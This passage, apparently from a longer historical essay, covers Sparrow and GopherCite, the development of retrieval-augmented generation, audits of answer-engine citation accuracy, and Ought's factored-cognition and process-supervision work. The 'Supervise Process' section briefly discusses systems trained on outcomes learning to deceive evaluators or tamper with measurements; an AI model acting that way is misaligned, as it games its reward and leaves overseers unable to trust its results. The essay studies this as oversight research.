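Google didn't need Sparrow to have a chatbot that used search, because LaMDA could already look things up and show a web address as support. LaMDA's developers had also collected ratings for individual safety rules. They trained it by imitation and ranked its answers, without reinforcement learning.

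Google also had reasons to wait. It had blamed security concerns for its failure to turn its chatbots into products, and according to Wikipedia it saw a greater "reputational risk" in moving quickly than the much smaller OpenAI faced. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, blames internal power struggles and risk aversion for Google's slow progress. The blog post *Book Review* puts more of the blame on Hassabis, who had little interest in language models. Both explain why Google fell behind in general, so they are only indirect evidence about Sparrow.

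In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to speed up its work (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The merger would have made it easier for Sparrow's data, methods or staff to contribute to Gemini, but it does not show that they did. A resemblance between GopherCite and Google's later tools for checking a chatbot's answers does not show that the tools came from GopherCite either, since LaMDA had also used search to support its claims. Tracing Gemini or these tools to the DeepMind projects would require something like Hilton's and Schulman's first-hand accounts of how WebGPT led to ChatGPT.

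Sparrow helps in estimating OpenAI's counterfactual effect. Two months before ChatGPT's release, DeepMind had a chatbot trained with RLHF that could also search and cite evidence. This suggests that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT mattered more than any technique that only OpenAI had. But it does not show that RLHF would have spread as quickly without safety researchers. Glaese and colleagues built on OpenAI's published methods, and Irving had worked at OpenAI. Sparrow was also partly a safety project, so it came from the same research tradition as the work it might have replaced.

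### Where the ideas and people went

GopherCite has a clearer link to OpenAI's products than to Google's. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's browsing plugin in March 2023, it named GopherCite among the work that had motivated the plugin, and listed Jacob Menick, GopherCite's first author, as a contributor to the plugins announced that day. According to his career profile on The Org, Menick led GopherCite at DeepMind, left in May 2022 and joined OpenAI that September. He later led OpenAI's GPT-4o mini project, and in February 2025 he joined the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

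OpenAI's acknowledgment and Menick's move are good evidence that GopherCite's ideas reached the company, but not that they changed the plugin much. OpenAI already had WebGPT, and the plugin announcement mentions citations but not an exact quotation guaranteed for each claim, as in GopherCite. Menick had also worked on several of DeepMind's main language models, so his general experience of training large models may have been more useful to OpenAI than anything specific to GopherCite.

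Irving left the industry to become research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. UKTN reported the appointment in February 2024 in *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), and he later became the institute's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking of the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, though he now plans to concentrate on alignment. He told Time that economic pressure makes it hard for AI companies to put safety first even when they want to. Before ChatGPT gave Google a reason to hurry, he had been able to keep DeepMind's Sparrow out of commercial use while he thought it too flawed.

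## Retrieval, from a knowledge technique to answer engines

GopherCite and Sparrow got their evidence from Google Search. By then, researchers at Google and Facebook had spent about two years working on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies a language model with documents to use in its answer. They mainly wanted to expand the models' knowledge, and AI safety had little to do with it. Companies now use RAG in answer engines, which answer questions in prose from web pages and usually cite them. The history of RAG helps in judging whether assistants that cite sources would have appeared without WebGPT and DeepMind's projects.

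### How a model finds and uses a passage

Older search systems match words. Asked "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", such a system may miss a passage that calls Sauron a villain but doesn't contain the words "bad guy". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by turning questions and passages into vectors, or lists of numbers. One neural network encodes the question and another encodes each passage. The system scores a passage's relevance by taking the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts both networks to score passages that answer a question higher than those that don't.

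A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the Facebook team could compute the vectors for all 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance. On NaturalQuestions, the set of factual questions later used to test GopherCite, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for a standard keyword method. A thousand training examples were enough to beat the keyword method. The keyword method did better on one dataset, probably because the people who wrote its questions were looking at the passages and reused their wording.

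Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected this retriever to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, and gave the technique its name. The probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), with P(z | x) = e^(s(x, z)) / Σ e^(s(x, z′)).

Here z is one of the top passages (five or ten in training), s(x, z) is its inner product with the question, and both sums run over those passages. The system computes how likely the answer is given each passage, weights that probability by the passage's relevance, and adds up the results.

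Suppose the vectors had only two entries and the question about the bad guy became (2, 1). With three invented passages, the calculation for the answer "Sauron" would be:

| Passage about | Vector | Inner product | Weight | Chance of "Sauron" given the passage | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The villain | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | 0.9 | 0.599 |
| The cast | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.245 | 0.3 | 0.073 |
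| The filming | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

The total is 0.681, so the model gives "Sauron" a 68% chance.

Nobody has to tell the system which passage was the right one. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, a Google paper published a few months before RAG, showed that training changes each passage's score in proportion to

P(z | x) × [ P(y | x, z) / P(y | x) − 1 ],

where y is the correct answer. This is positive only if the passage makes the correct answer more likely than it is on average. In the example, it is about +0.21 for the passage about the villain, −0.14 for the cast and −0.08 for the filming, so the retriever learns to rank the first one higher.

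REALM learned this way during pretraining, by filling in missing words. For example, finding a document about a pyramid's top stone helps the model complete "the ___ at the top of the pyramid". But as the network learned, the stored document vectors went out of date, and the team had to recompute them every few hundred steps. Lewis and colleagues avoided recomputing them by keeping the passage vectors fixed and training only the question encoder and BART.

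### What the first papers were for

Guu and colleagues wanted to know what a model had learned and where that knowledge was stored, which is hard to tell when the facts are spread across a network's parameters. They also noted that storing more facts this way requires ever-larger networks. Lewis and colleagues focused on "knowledge-intensive" tasks, which a person could not reasonably do without looking something up. They listed three weaknesses of ordinary language models: their knowledge is hard to revise or expand, their predictions are hard to explain, and they may hallucinate.

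So truthfulness was one motive, but not the main one. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which looks back on this research, likewise describes the problem as expensive updates and facts that are hard to trace to a source.

On NaturalQuestions, RAG answered 44.5% of questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for a model without retrieval that had over 25 times as many parameters as BART. To test whether RAG's knowledge could be updated, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. Using Wikipedia from 2016, RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Switching to the 2018 version, without retraining the model, raised its accuracy on the 2018 leaders to 68%.

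Lewis and colleagues also tested the factual accuracy of text the model generated. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with one clue in each pair written by RAG and the other by BART alone. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues presented the improved accuracy as a benefit to society as well as a better result, but they did not connect it to supervising advanced AI. The risks they discussed were misleading news, spam and lost jobs.

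RAG was therefore a capabilities technique that also made models more accurate. WebGPT began with truthfulness as a main aim and ended up with a similar design.

### Does retrieval reduce hallucination?

The first thorough test of retrieval in conversation was *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, from Facebook in April 2021. Shuster, Poff and colleagues trained models on chats in which one person could consult Wikipedia, then tested them on topics that had not come up in training. Researchers from the same laboratory checked 100 responses. BART without retrieval made false statements in 68.2% of its responses, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% for the models with retrieval. One of BART's responses gave 1931 as the birth year of the French footballer Thierry Henry, who was born in 1977, and placed him in England's youth teams.

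The effect is large, though the test favoured retrieval. The conversations were about subjects that Wikipedia covers, and the judges saw a retrieved passage next to the response, so they could probably tell which models used retrieval.

Retrieving more passages did not always help. When the best model was given 25 passages instead of five, its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. A version of RAG that could draw each word from a different passage hallucinated more than one that used a single passage for the whole response (17.0% against 9.6%). Combining sources seems to introduce errors. The judges also found the most accurate model less engaging than plain BART, so training models on human preferences could reward less accurate responses.

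In July 2021, five months before OpenAI announced WebGPT, Facebook released a chatbot that searched the live web. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) explains that the company built the chatbot on RAG. It reads the conversation, writes a search query, sends it to a search engine such as Bing and uses the results in its reply. Facebook emphasised that the chatbot would stay up to date. Older chatbots still described the American footballer Tom Brady as a New England Patriots player after he had left the team.

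The chatbot learned to search by imitating people. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) collected 9,633 conversations in which one of the paid participants could search the web, and trained models to write that person's queries and replies. Unlike WebGPT, these models did not choose which links to follow and were not trained on human comparisons.

Crowdworkers who chatted with a version of the system marked 5.3% of its responses as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for a model without search. With about 750 responses from each, chance could explain the gap. Facebook announced a bigger drop, from 9.1% for the previous BlenderBot to 3.0% for the new one, and credited search. But the new chatbot also had a long-term memory, so search wasn't the only difference between the two.

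Both models without search in these studies were based on BART, yet researchers found falsehoods in 68% of one model's responses and crowdworkers found them in only 7% of the other's. The conversations and training data differed, but so did the checking. Shuster's judges had reference material, whereas the crowdworkers marked replies as they chatted. This fits the WebGPT team's suspicion that people miss subtle hallucinations when they have no sources to check against, and it suggests that the later study undercounted falsehoods.

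### From research models to products

Companies that adopted the technique mostly kept the general idea but dropped the joint training of retriever and writer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) describes an answer engine as giving a large language model the user's question and material from a search, often the results of an ordinary search engine. The model then writes an answer with numbered links. Newer language models could read several pages at once and follow instructions about them, so developers no longer needed to train a special system for each task.

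Microsoft's Bing Chat worked this way, as did products from start-ups such as Perplexity. Microsoft reported 45 million chats in the first month of Bing Chat's public preview in 2023. Businesses use the same method to search their own contracts, manuals and records. They can do so because, as the test with world leaders showed, changing the collection of documents changes what the model can answer, with no retraining. Lewis and colleagues had already suggested giving RAG a collection of medical texts, or using it to help people with their jobs.

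Google brought the technique to its largest audience with AI Overviews, short generated answers with links that it began putting at the top of its search results in 2024. They now have more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* that they appeared on most of the searches for large brands' names checked in recent tracking, though people making such searches may only want the company's website.

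### How accurate the answer engines are

Liu and colleagues made the first large audit. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each of four products: Bing Chat, Perplexity, YouChat and NeevaAI. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four people then judged the answers on two measures:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support.
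- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

An answer with three fully supported sentences and eight citations, only three of which provide any support, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 37.5%. The four products averaged 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision. One product wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited reported that Webb had confirmed its first such planet.

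The 51.5% recall is the share of sentences that the cited pages supported, so the remaining sentences were not necessarily false. The judges required a source even for obvious facts, such as that the Pope is Catholic, whereas WebGPT's labellers had accepted common knowledge without one. More troubling, answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some products copied or closely paraphrased their sources, which kept the citations accurate but brought in irrelevant material. OpenAI's summarization team had met a similar problem in 2019, when its most accurate summaries were mostly copied sentences.

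The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, tested whether eight chatbots could identify the source of a news excerpt. For its March 2025 report in CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, it took excerpts from 200 articles and asked each chatbot for the headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

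Most of them sounded confident. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones, but also more wrong, because they declined less often. In 2022, GopherCite had improved its accuracy by saying "I don't know" to the hardest questions, but these products made little use of that option.

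OpenAI replied that it helps users find good content through summaries, quotations and clear links, and that it had worked with partners to improve its citations. Microsoft said that it respects the standard websites use to tell automated programs to keep out. Neither company addressed the specific findings, and the others did not respond. The Tow Center acknowledged that its task may not reflect how people normally use chatbots and that it ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the chatbots from their sites. The result is good evidence that the chatbots should have declined to answer more often, but it does not measure how often they are wrong on everyday questions.

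Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested AI assistants on more typical questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and reports a significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%). Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its responses, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%.

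When a French broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio sketch as a serious source, altered a quotation from it and linked to a video from a different news organisation. The assistants did better on simple, stable facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists asked for answers based on their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which gave the assistants an extra way to fail. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and the share of responses with a significant problem in its own results fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one.

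In one of the newest audits, the start-up Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times, using 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved to a newer version of its Gemini model. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Search Engine Land describes one error in which Google gave the wrong year for when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the pages it cited either did not support that year or contradicted it.

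Google told The Deep View that the study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, and its questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that Google said contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. These are reasonable objections to the exact figures, but they are less convincing against the fall in support for correct answers, since both rounds used the same kind of test. A grader's mistakes could still affect one model more than another.

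The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate across all of them would produce 51 million wrong answers. The estimate therefore depends on a large share of searches producing an overview, and on ordinary searches being as difficult as Oumi's questions.

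*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a larger audit of 55,393 queries, found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. This rate isn't directly comparable to Oumi's 56%, because Oumi counted an answer as unsupported if the linked pages did not back all of it. If every answer contained seven claims, and each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 56% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

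These audits used such different tasks that their error rates do not form a trend. The BBC and Oumi each compared answers over time, and both found improvement. But in Oumi's test, the links became less useful for checking the answers even as the answers became more accurate, perhaps because the newer model relied more on what it had learned in training. This trade-off may be good for a company that sells answers, but it is worse for scalable oversight, which needs claims that people can check easily.

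The audits also do not show how much retrieval helped. Shuster and colleagues had tested the same models with search turned off, but Liu and colleagues, the Tow Center and the broadcasters did not. Retrieval can help only if the product runs a search. In a later article, CJR argued that a chatbot advertised as having live search is defective if it does not search when asked a simple question about current events.

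### Would citing assistants have come anyway?

The best evidence that answer engines would have developed without WebGPT is the work published before December 2021, which WebGPT could not have influenced. Google had published REALM, and Facebook had published dense retrieval, RAG and a chatbot that wrote its own search queries. Komeili and colleagues had noted that people could check which documents their model used, and had suggested giving models web access for "goal-directed tasks", which is close to a browsing agent. Adding numbered links to such systems was a fairly small step, and search companies already had the web indexes and the customers.

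But Liu and colleagues wrote that the four products they audited "pattern after prior work", and gave the papers on WebGPT, GopherCite, Sparrow and LaMDA as examples. Safety was a motive for the first three. Liu and colleagues were describing the products from outside the companies, so their account is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own statement that WebGPT motivated ChatGPT's browser. Still, it shows that by 2023 well-informed researchers saw the safety projects as the main models for an assistant that cites sources, even though RAG was older.

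Search was also only part of these products' appeal. Facebook's chatbot could search the web in 2021, but it drew far less attention than ChatGPT did a year later without search. Bing Chat ran on an OpenAI model, and RLHF contributed a good deal to that model's skill at conversation. Without the safety projects, assistants might still have been able to look things up but been less pleasant to use, at least for a while.

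Companies would therefore very likely have connected language models to search without any safety project, and would likely have linked to their sources. The evidence is weaker that they would have attached a citation to each sentence, which was central to WebGPT but not to the earlier Facebook systems. Other groups were within a few months of WebGPT on most of the technology, so its work on browsing and citing probably brought such assistants forward by a year at most. WebGPT's chat version may have had a larger effect on answer engines, because ChatGPT's success gave Microsoft and Google an urgent reason to release products that their researchers could already have built.

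## Ought's experiments in breaking questions into parts

A citation lets a reader check one claim against one page. But the answer to a hard question may rest on hundreds of claims and the reasoning that connects them, which is too much for one reader to check. Ought wanted to know whether many people, or many copies of a model, could share that work if each saw only a small piece of it.

### What factored cognition requires

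In a July 2018 progress update, Ought (2018) described its project as dividing difficult questions among agents "who don't know the big picture". In an ordinary team building a car, by contrast, everyone knows what they are building.

The condition comes from iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate small steps of human thinking. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, explains that training a model to deliberate requires a record of people deliberating, and that Ought knew only one concrete way to get one, which was to break deliberation into many small tasks. If hard questions can't be split this way, systems built by amplification will be weaker than competing systems, and developers will have little reason to use them.

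Ought gave an example in a question-and-answer session in 2022. A researcher wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The question splits like this:

- Were the participants blinded?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs of the paper are about placebos?
      - Does this paragraph state that there was one?
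  - Did the participants know whether they were in the placebo group?
- Were the researchers blinded?

The worker at the bottom reads one paragraph and returns a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. The worker above combines these answers without reading the paper. Each judgement is easy to check, but a worker who sees only one paragraph may not notice that the paragraph describes a trial run by other researchers.

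### Passing problems between strangers

In autumn 2018 Ought tried a simple version in which people worked one after another. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems solved by writing code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new.

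A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading what others had tried. Turns went better when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

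The players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, so the failures may be weak evidence about decomposition itself. Goldhaber and Evans drew no firm conclusion.

Ought's other experiments used a web app called Mosaic, which arranged questions and subquestions in a tree. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In most sessions, people worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Ought judged factored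 cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that it had not yet reached the difficult part.

### Judging experts who have read more

In March 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to judge answers, in experiments that resembled debate. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku puzzle, and a method for judging answers could be applied to any expert, including a model that nobody understood.

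A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, and the review was much longer. Two experts had read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a different judge decided which expert's reply was honest, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could mislead but could not misquote the review.

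By October, Ought (2019) had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree grew to 42 subquestions and involved 22 people over more than two months, but never produced a final answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the strategies worked only under these rules and for music reviews. It decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them in smaller pieces.

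The result was a simpler experiment on Roger Ebert's film reviews, which Ought (2020) described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* that January. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimate for any step fell below a threshold, the method rejected the whole claim.

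Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims. It also tested a shorter version of each argument and the claim alone.

| What the judges had | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates for each row after seeing the data. This tuning gave 55% accuracy even to judges who saw only the claim and were therefore guessing. With three other settings, accuracy on the longest arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%. The point of factored cognition was that a deeper tree would help, but the last two rows differ by only about two arguments, which is too few to show this.

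The errors are more informative. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for that was scattered across the review, and no short quotation could convey it. More often, judges overlooked that a key part of the claim had no support. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, so could not point out the gap.

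Such errors matter more in longer arguments. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will accept all of a sound 4-step argument 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but all of a sound 40-step argument only 1.5% of the time. To accept the whole 40-step argument 90% of the time, they would have to accept each step 99.7% of the time. Asking several people to judge the same step helps if they make different mistakes, but not if most of them miss the same gap, as they did here.

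### Funding and the move to language models

Ought's largest known supporter in these years was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which considered factored cognition relevant to reducing risks from advanced AI. It recommended grants of $525,000 in 2018 and $1,000,000 over two years in 2019. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a third grant of $1,593,333 in January 2020, bringing the total to about $3.1 million. A committee collectively set the size of the 2020 grant. Paul Christiano also donated, as did Nisan Stiennon, who was first author of OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper.

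Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It later explained that choosing a good task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the staff could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was badly chosen. They also doubted that findings about film reviews would apply to anything people would eventually use, whereas a product would supply real tasks and users.

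Ought had always planned to replace its participants with models. In 2019 it fine-tuned GPT-2 to split up questions such as which role in *Finding Nemo* went to the actress who played Martha Alston. The system searched Google for the answer to each part and combined the results. It got about 30% of such questions right, which Ought called weak evidence that the approach was promising.

Elicit began as a tool for forecasters. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought recalled that the software for making forecasts often mattered less than the research and reasoning behind them, so the team focused on those instead and built an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought changed direction without settling its original hypothesis. People had solved some problems in pieces, but slowly, and Ought did not know whether the difficulty came from factored cognition or from its experiments.

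### "Supervise Process, not Outcomes"

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, April 2022) explains why Ought continued to break up tasks. An outcome-based system adjusts all its parts according to how good the final result looks. In a process-based system, people understand what each part is for and supervise it directly. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of the second approach. Engineers had reason to trust it because they understood its parts and how they fitted together. They could not launch a thousand telescopes and keep the design that worked.

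The argument for splitting long tasks into short steps is that people could then supervise the work without waiting for the final outcome. Nobody can train a model on the results of 30-year forecasts, because the results arrive too late. If AI learns only from outcomes, it will therefore become good at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people or keeping them watching videos, before it becomes good at policy or planning.

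The long-term half starts from the same worry as scalable oversight, that a system trained on outcomes will learn to win approval, perhaps by deceiving its evaluators or tampering with the measurements. If each part were instead included because of an argument that it does its job, no part would be rewarded for such tricks. Ought said almost none of this was original to it and credited most of the new ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher.

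Ought placed WebGPT between the two approaches because people could follow its steps but it could learn to run whatever searches led to highly rated answers, even ones a person would not have chosen.

An obvious problem with building a system from separate parts is that end-to-end training, which adjusts the whole system towards its final results, usually performs better. Vision and language programs once had carefully designed stages, but systems trained end to end overtook them. Ought conceded that training a process-based system this way could almost always improve it on any single measure, but its parts would then no longer mean what their designers intended.

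Ought replied that process-based systems did not have to win everywhere. If early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want an alternative for the most important decisions, and someone had to develop it in advance. Ought thought a world of mostly process-based systems with a little end-to-end training would probably be safe enough. It also hoped that laws or professional norms might favour systems whose reasoning people could inspect.

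This reply depends on people noticing the trouble. But the essay warns about systems that look good while failing in ways nobody can measure, and a customer of such a system would see no reason to switch to a weaker one. The essay also offered no experiment comparing the two approaches. When Ought invited other researchers to a meeting on factored cognition that year, it listed comparing how the two approaches improve with scale as one direction for future research.

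One reader suggested devoting scarce human attention to better measures of outcomes rather than complicated processes. Another worried that the individual parts could be misaligned. Ought answered that smaller models with narrower jobs would be easier to test and have less room to hide anything, and it accepted that some end-to-end training was unavoidable. OpenAI later trained deep research end to end, a strong example in favor of that approach.

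### The tools Ought released

In autumn 2022, Ought (2022) released two resources for other researchers. One, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), is a programming library that records every call a program makes to a language model. A developer can open the record in a browser as a tree and click on any step to see the exact prompt and reply. The program can also send its questions to a person, or show the person a model's answer to correct.

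The accompanying tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), teaches readers to write such programs, including one that runs a debate between two models. Another program answers questions about a scientific paper. It prompts the model with each paragraph separately to judge whether it answers the question, and records the probability the model assigns to "Yes". It then prompts the model to answer the question using the highest-scoring paragraphs.

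### What "Iterated Decomposition" found

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues used ICE to improve Elicit. At the time, Elicit answered questions about a paper by having a small ranking model pick one paragraph and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answer from it. The researchers ran this process on papers for which they had correct answers, used ICE to find the step that had failed, improved it or split it into smaller steps, and tried again.

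| Task | Test cases | Elicit's method | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

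In the first task, Elicit erred only on trials that did have a placebo, and in those the ranking model had missed the clearest passage. The researchers added two lines of reasoning. One identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group, as a human reader might. The other worked out what every paragraph implied about a placebo and combined the answers. ICE's records showed that nearly all the improvement came from the second. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did almost as well, at 94%, but it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases.

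For the last four tasks, the researchers found a neat way to choose paragraphs. They gave the model a question and a paragraph, then measured how strongly it expected the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The score was

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the sentence's i-th token and t is the number of tokens. If a three-token sentence had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score would be about 0.87. With 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 it would be 0.43, which suggests that the paragraph does contain an answer. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, this method and a suitable cut-off found 76% of the relevant paragraphs, compared with 9% for Elicit's method of taking one.

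Better selection raised accuracy on that question from 53% to 61%. Showing the model examples of experts' answers raised it further to 70%, but this improves a prompt without breaking up the task. Examples also accounted for 14 of the 31 points gained on the language-processing papers. Because the baseline already worked in two steps, the table compares simpler decompositions with better ones. Putting the paper's text into a single prompt, which was the closest to no decomposition, scored 69% and 30% on the two placebo tasks. The final version clearly beat that, but mostly by helping a model that handled long texts badly, and later models would need that help less.

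The researchers also had the correct answers throughout, and although they supervised the steps, they judged each change by its outcome. The paper therefore shows that visible steps make a program easier to repair, which is useful to any developer. The researchers did not test whether people can trust a process when nobody knows the right answer. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

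### Did the work feed general AI capabilities?

Some readers feared that Ought's work could be dangerous. In the 2022 session, one asked why Ought thought a system able to plan its way through vague, complicated problems "won't kill us all", and pointed out that good reasoning could also help someone design military robots. Ought replied that a tool is most useful for the purpose it was built for, and said it could monitor and restrict misuse. That reply is reasonable for software that reads medical trials, but less convincing for the general-purpose reasoning that Ought hoped to automate eventually.

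There is little evidence that Ought's methods spread. By the time its paper appeared, many others were already splitting up tasks for language models. The paper's survey lists more than 30 of their works, nearly all from 2022. They include ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches, and Decomposed Prompting, in which it passes subtasks to specialised programs. Both came out in October 2022, within weeks of ICE, so neither is likely to have come from ICE. Engineers had also been building language software in stages for decades.

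The clearest stated influence was on debugging. In January 2023, LangChain, a library for building applications and agents out of several model calls, introduced a way to inspect each step. Its announcement mentioned "great work already" on the problem and named ICE and *langchain-visualizer*, which an outside developer had adapted from ICE. But Reppert and colleagues cite LangChain as earlier work and thank its creator, Harrison Chase, for comments on their draft. ICE remained a niche tool, with 563 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

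Ought may have had more influence through the people who worked with it. In 2019 Jeff Wu helped it fine-tune GPT-2, while Long Ouyang and Beth Barnes commented regularly on its experiments. Wu and Ouyang went on to OpenAI's book-summarization project, which split up its task much as Ought had proposed. William Saunders, first author of the film-review report, later worked on WebGPT. But Christiano had been promoting these ideas to both organisations, so it is unclear from the shared staff which organisation influenced the other.

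Ought cared most about giving each worker a narrow view of the problem and supervising each one separately. Agents that plan a task and work through it step by step resemble factored cognition but lack these features. In ReAct, one model sees the whole problem and everything it has done so far. Deep research learned from rewards for its final answers. Ought's own Elicit was the product that came closest to what it wanted.

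## Elicit as a company after 2023

In August 2022 about 10,000 people used Elicit each month, and Ought was experimenting with asking them for donations. Four years later, Elicit is a company, and drug developers are among its main customers. It still breaks research into visible steps, but it now uses other companies' models for much of the work in those steps.

### The separation from Ought

In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Evans, Christiano and Cotton-Barratt approved the sale as Ought's board. According to their statement, they had no conflicts of interest in the new company, took advice from non-profit lawyers and used an independent valuation. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who became Elicit's chief executive, was no longer on the board.

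Ought kept shares in Elicit and planned to do very little for the next few years. It may resume its work if Elicit returns profits to its investors. The board also thought it might be important to keep AI's ability to help people answer hard questions "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time".

The new Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It raised $9 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm Fifty Years, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of the individual investors. By then Elicit claimed more than 200,000 users a month, including researchers at Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI.

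### What Elicit does with a research question

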